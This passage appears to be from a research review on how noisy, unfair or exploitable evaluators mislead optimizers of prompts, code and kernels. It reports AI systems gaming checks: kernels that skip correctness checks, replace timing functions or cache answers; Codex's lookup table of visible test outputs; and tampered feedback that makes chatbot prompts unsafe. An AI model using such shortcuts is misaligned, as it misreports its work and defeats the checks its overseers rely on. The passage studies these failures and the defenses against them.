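*Prompt Reinforcing for Long-term Planning of Large Language Models* (Lin, Lubis and colleagues, 2025) tested these three levels of noise on a system that books hotels, restaurants and trains in conversation with a simulated user. An external evaluator judges whether each dialogue succeeded. A language model comments on the dialogues, and another rewrites the system's prompt. Each round produces two new prompts, and the one with the better validation score goes on to the next.

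The system improved about as much with 20% or 40% of the external evaluations flipped as it did with accurate evaluations, but it improved less with 60% flipped. The 40% result is surprising because that much noise should hide most differences between prompts.

The researchers attribute this to the optimizer's other source of information, a model that comments on every turn. It predicts the user's mood and whether the dialogue will succeed, and suggests an improvement, all without relying on the external evaluator's verdict. If the system books a hotel for the wrong night, the comment on that turn can identify the mistake even when the evaluator records a success.

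This is plausible, but the validation scores may also have helped. If they stayed accurate, they would have filtered out some revisions based on false verdicts. The optimizer may also have barely needed the verdicts, as in the experiment where wrong labels did no detectable harm. Each noise level had only four training runs, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed.

### Feedback on each turn or at the end

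Lin and colleagues also compared comments on every turn with a single comment at the end. They tested the booking system and systems that write database queries for a user who reveals the request gradually. The table shows success rates averaged over five models used as the system for the queries, and over five models used to write the comments and prompts for the bookings.

| Feedback | Database queries | Bookings |
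|---|---|---|
| None (original prompt) | 33.3% | 42.0% |
| At the end | 38.8% | 56.5% |
| On every turn | 40.8% | 57.5% |
| On every turn, plus earlier prompts and their feedback | 47.7% | 61.9% |

Commenting on every turn added only one or two points. In the booking task, it made early progress faster and steadier, but commenting at the end of the dialogue eventually led to similar results. Showing the optimizer its earlier prompts and their feedback helped more, adding 6.9 points for queries and 4.4 for bookings. The tables don't include end-of-dialogue comments combined with that history, so the larger gain may not depend on turn-by-turn feedback.

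### Lucky winners

Random errors do more damage when a search builds on whichever candidate scored best. Suppose 100 candidates are equally good, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will be about 2.5 points too high on average, and the search will treat that candidate as an improvement.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in AIDE², a system that repeatedly rewrites the code of an AI research agent. Over eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. It averages several runs of each task before comparing two agents, but the researchers warn that one false acceptance can still derail the later search.

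The search also produced its own safeguard against lucky scores. The final agent subtracts a penalty from a candidate's score if the score is far from the median of the top candidates. However, the penalty leaves the ranking unchanged. When the researchers replayed the rule on the test runs, it never affected which candidate the agent chose.

### A baseline that was too slow

Averaging can't correct a comparison that is unfair in every run. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, tests models on writing kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors, and compares the kernels' speed with PyTorch's. The standard comparison runs PyTorch with a faster mode for multiplying matrices turned off, although recent NVIDIA chips support that mode and a developer can turn it on with one line of code. A model's kernel can use the mode and appear much faster than PyTorch.

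*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turned the mode on for PyTorch and added stricter tests of correctness. The average speed of GPT-5.5's kernels fell from 1.43 to 0.88 times PyTorch's. On problems that combine several operations, the fairer baseline alone lowered it from 1.67 to 0.88, and the stricter tests then lowered it to 0.85. Timing every kernel a thousand times would have made the measurements more precise, but the comparison would still have been unfair. The speedups over PyTorch in *optimize_anything* also depend on which mode PyTorch used.

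One task was to write a kernel that computes ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The standard test inputs were all between 0 and 1, so GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the shape used in the test. The kernel passed and appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch. It fails Zhang and colleagues' stricter tests, which also use negative, larger and much smaller numbers.

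GPT-5.5 wrote these kernels without feedback from earlier attempts. An optimizer that sees its scores and tries again has more opportunities to find such shortcuts.

### Optimizers that exploit the evaluator

Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. In a well-known case from February 2025, the company Sakana AI announced an evolutionary search that used language models to write kernels, and reported speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch. A Twitter user then examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check (Import AI, 2025). The company admitted this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

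The revised work, Sakana AI's *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, uses a new benchmark with more varied test conditions and adds language models that check kernels for errors. Memory handling is a recurring weakness in these evaluators. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists kernels that pass despite doing nothing, because of how the evaluator reuses memory.

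NVIDIA had similar trouble with an agent that revised kernels over several rounds. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) report flagging 14.5% of the agent's submissions for reward hacking. The table shows some of the flaws it exploited.

| What the kernel did | What the evaluator missed | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Moved work to a separate queue | The timer covered only the main queue | Ban extra queues |
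| Saved its answer during the correctness check and returned it during timing | Timed runs repeated the same inputs | Copy the inputs to a new memory address for each run |
| Replaced the timing function | Submitted code could alter the evaluator's functions | Check those functions before and after each run |
| Calculated with less precision | The permitted error was too large | Tighten the limit |

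A language model also reads every submission for tricks that the automatic checks miss, and a person reviews any kernel that might become a new baseline. These defenses can also hinder honest programs that use extra queues to run faster.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example of a search choosing the wrong program. The benchmark gives coding agents a specification and visible tests, then measures the result on hidden tests. In one search, OpenAI's Codex had to write a C compiler. It first produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it wrote a 2,900-line table that stored the correct outputs for the visible test programs. The search selected the table because it passed 97% of the visible tests, although it passed none of the hidden ones.

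Most failures in *SpecBench* were less blatant. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its features worked separately but not together. The benchmark counts the whole gap between visible and hidden scores as reward hacking, but part of that gap comes from unfinished work.

Longer searches can make the problem worse. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* counts cases in which an agent's visible score improved but its performance on hidden evaluations did not. The rate rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Asking the agents to criticize their own work lowered the rate by 17 to 19 percentage points in some kernel experiments, but it didn't consistently help with another set of programming problems and sometimes increased the rate.

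Training a model's weights on scores can strengthen these habits. *Kevin* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for writing kernels, found that small models often copied PyTorch's implementation. If every honest attempt in a group fails and one copy passes, only the copy gets a positive advantage, so training favors copying. The researchers switched to a stronger model, which could succeed honestly more often, and gave no reward to answers that called PyTorch's ready-made functions.

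A better score can also remove the benefit of an obvious shortcut. Mukherjee and Tanjim calculate their safety score as

0.5 × share of harmful requests refused + 0.5 × share of harmless requests answered

A harness that refuses everything gets 0.5, the same as one that answers everything, so neither shortcut can earn a high score.

### Detailed reports and reward hacking

A detailed report can make cheating easier if it reveals how the evaluator works. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), language models tried to pass tests without doing the tasks. On one KernelBench task, models that could read the evaluator's source code exploited a flaw twice, while all 49 attempts without the code missed it. The table of stored compiler outputs also depended on access to the test programs.

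But hiding the evaluator's code gives only limited protection. In the same study, models that saw only the task description still found ways to cheat on 323 of 1,968 tasks, or 16%.

A readable record gives an auditor something to examine. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) uses a language model as a judge and a program that analyzes which parts of the code can run. This helps catch answers that define a kernel but never use it. According to *SpecBench*, the benchmark *EvilGenie* (2025) showed that language-model judges were better than hidden tests at detecting reward hacking. But in another study that *SpecBench* cites, GPT-5.2 as a judge detected only 63% of the reward hacking in a collection covering 54 categories.

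Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* that tampering with a bare score is hard to detect because a number has so little meaning on its own.

None of these studies directly compares a long report with a short one from the same evaluator. *SpecBench* comes closest, by giving some agents extra visible tests that combined several features. With these tests, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 points to 9 for the database program, rose by 25 points for the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks.

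The optimizer and the auditor can get different reports, though. In the invoice system, the optimizer could receive feedback such as "a row is missing after the page break" on the training invoices, while only the auditor could see the evaluator's code and the hidden invoices. The auditor could also keep every trace and rejected prompt.

Access to the code also helps with defense. Zhong and colleagues had one model attack an evaluator and another repair it, then checked that honest solutions still passed. On KernelBench, the repairs cut the success rate of previously known exploits from 62% to 0%. On Terminal Bench, whose tasks have more varied tests, the rate fell only from 50% to 39%. Some KernelBench repairs also blocked a legitimate way to load custom code. The researchers had tested those repairs with only one honest solution per task, which didn't load code that way.

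### Leaked answers and overfitting

An optimizer can also get a high score because its environment contains the answers. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a training run at the AI company Poolside that gained 20% over a weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks. Its score of about 64% would have been the highest on the leaderboard. No other benchmark showed a similar jump, so the team suspected a leak and found that the task files still contained the projects' version histories.

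An optimizer can overfit even without a leak. If it reads feedback on the same 20 invoices for many rounds, it may write rules that suit only the suppliers on those invoices. The usual remedy is a final test set kept separate from the examples used for feedback and for choosing between revisions. Mukherjee and Tanjim, for example, give their optimizer 50 examples per task and hold out another 50 for the final evaluation.

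A test set used to choose among candidates gradually stops being a fair test, because the search keeps whatever happens to do well on it. In AIDE², the research agents see only public scores while they work, and their grades come from a hidden set. But the optimizer that rewrites the agents uses those grades to choose among 100 versions. Srikanth and colleagues therefore also tested the agents on four benchmarks not used in the search. The final agent matched or beat the company's hand-built agent on all four.

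The researchers also tested for reward hacking on separate kernel tasks. The original agent hacked the reward in about 21 of 38 cases (55%) and the final agent in about 12 (32%), compared with 39% for the hand-built agent. The researchers can't tell which rewrites caused the drop.

Hidden tests help only if they don't share the visible tests' flaw. Testing on new random numbers between 0 and 1 wouldn't have exposed the false ReLU kernel. Hidden software tasks that also contained their version histories would have produced the same inflated score at Poolside.

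### Tampered feedback

Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues tested what happens when someone deliberately corrupts the feedback while TextGrad optimizes a chatbot's instructions over 50 rounds. They measured the attack success rate (the share of harmful test requests that the chatbot fulfilled) and compared its highest value during optimization with its starting value.

Manipulated feedback made the optimized prompts much less safe than injected harmful queries did. It raised the attack success rate by as much as 0.48, while injected queries lowered it by 0.02 under the standard helpfulness score. The increase from manipulated feedback was nearly as large with Trace's optimizer, at 0.45, so the weakness isn't specific to TextGrad.

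Even with genuine feedback, injected queries raised the attack success rate by 0.16 and 0.18 under two other scores that put less weight on safety. Genuine feedback can therefore also lead an optimizer to unsafe instructions when the score doesn't put enough weight on safety.

One defense marks the feedback channel so the optimizer can tell genuine feedback from other text. This cut one attack's effect from 0.23 to 0.07 without making the chatbot less helpful. The researchers also suggest using several independent scores and investigating large disagreements between them, but they didn't test this.
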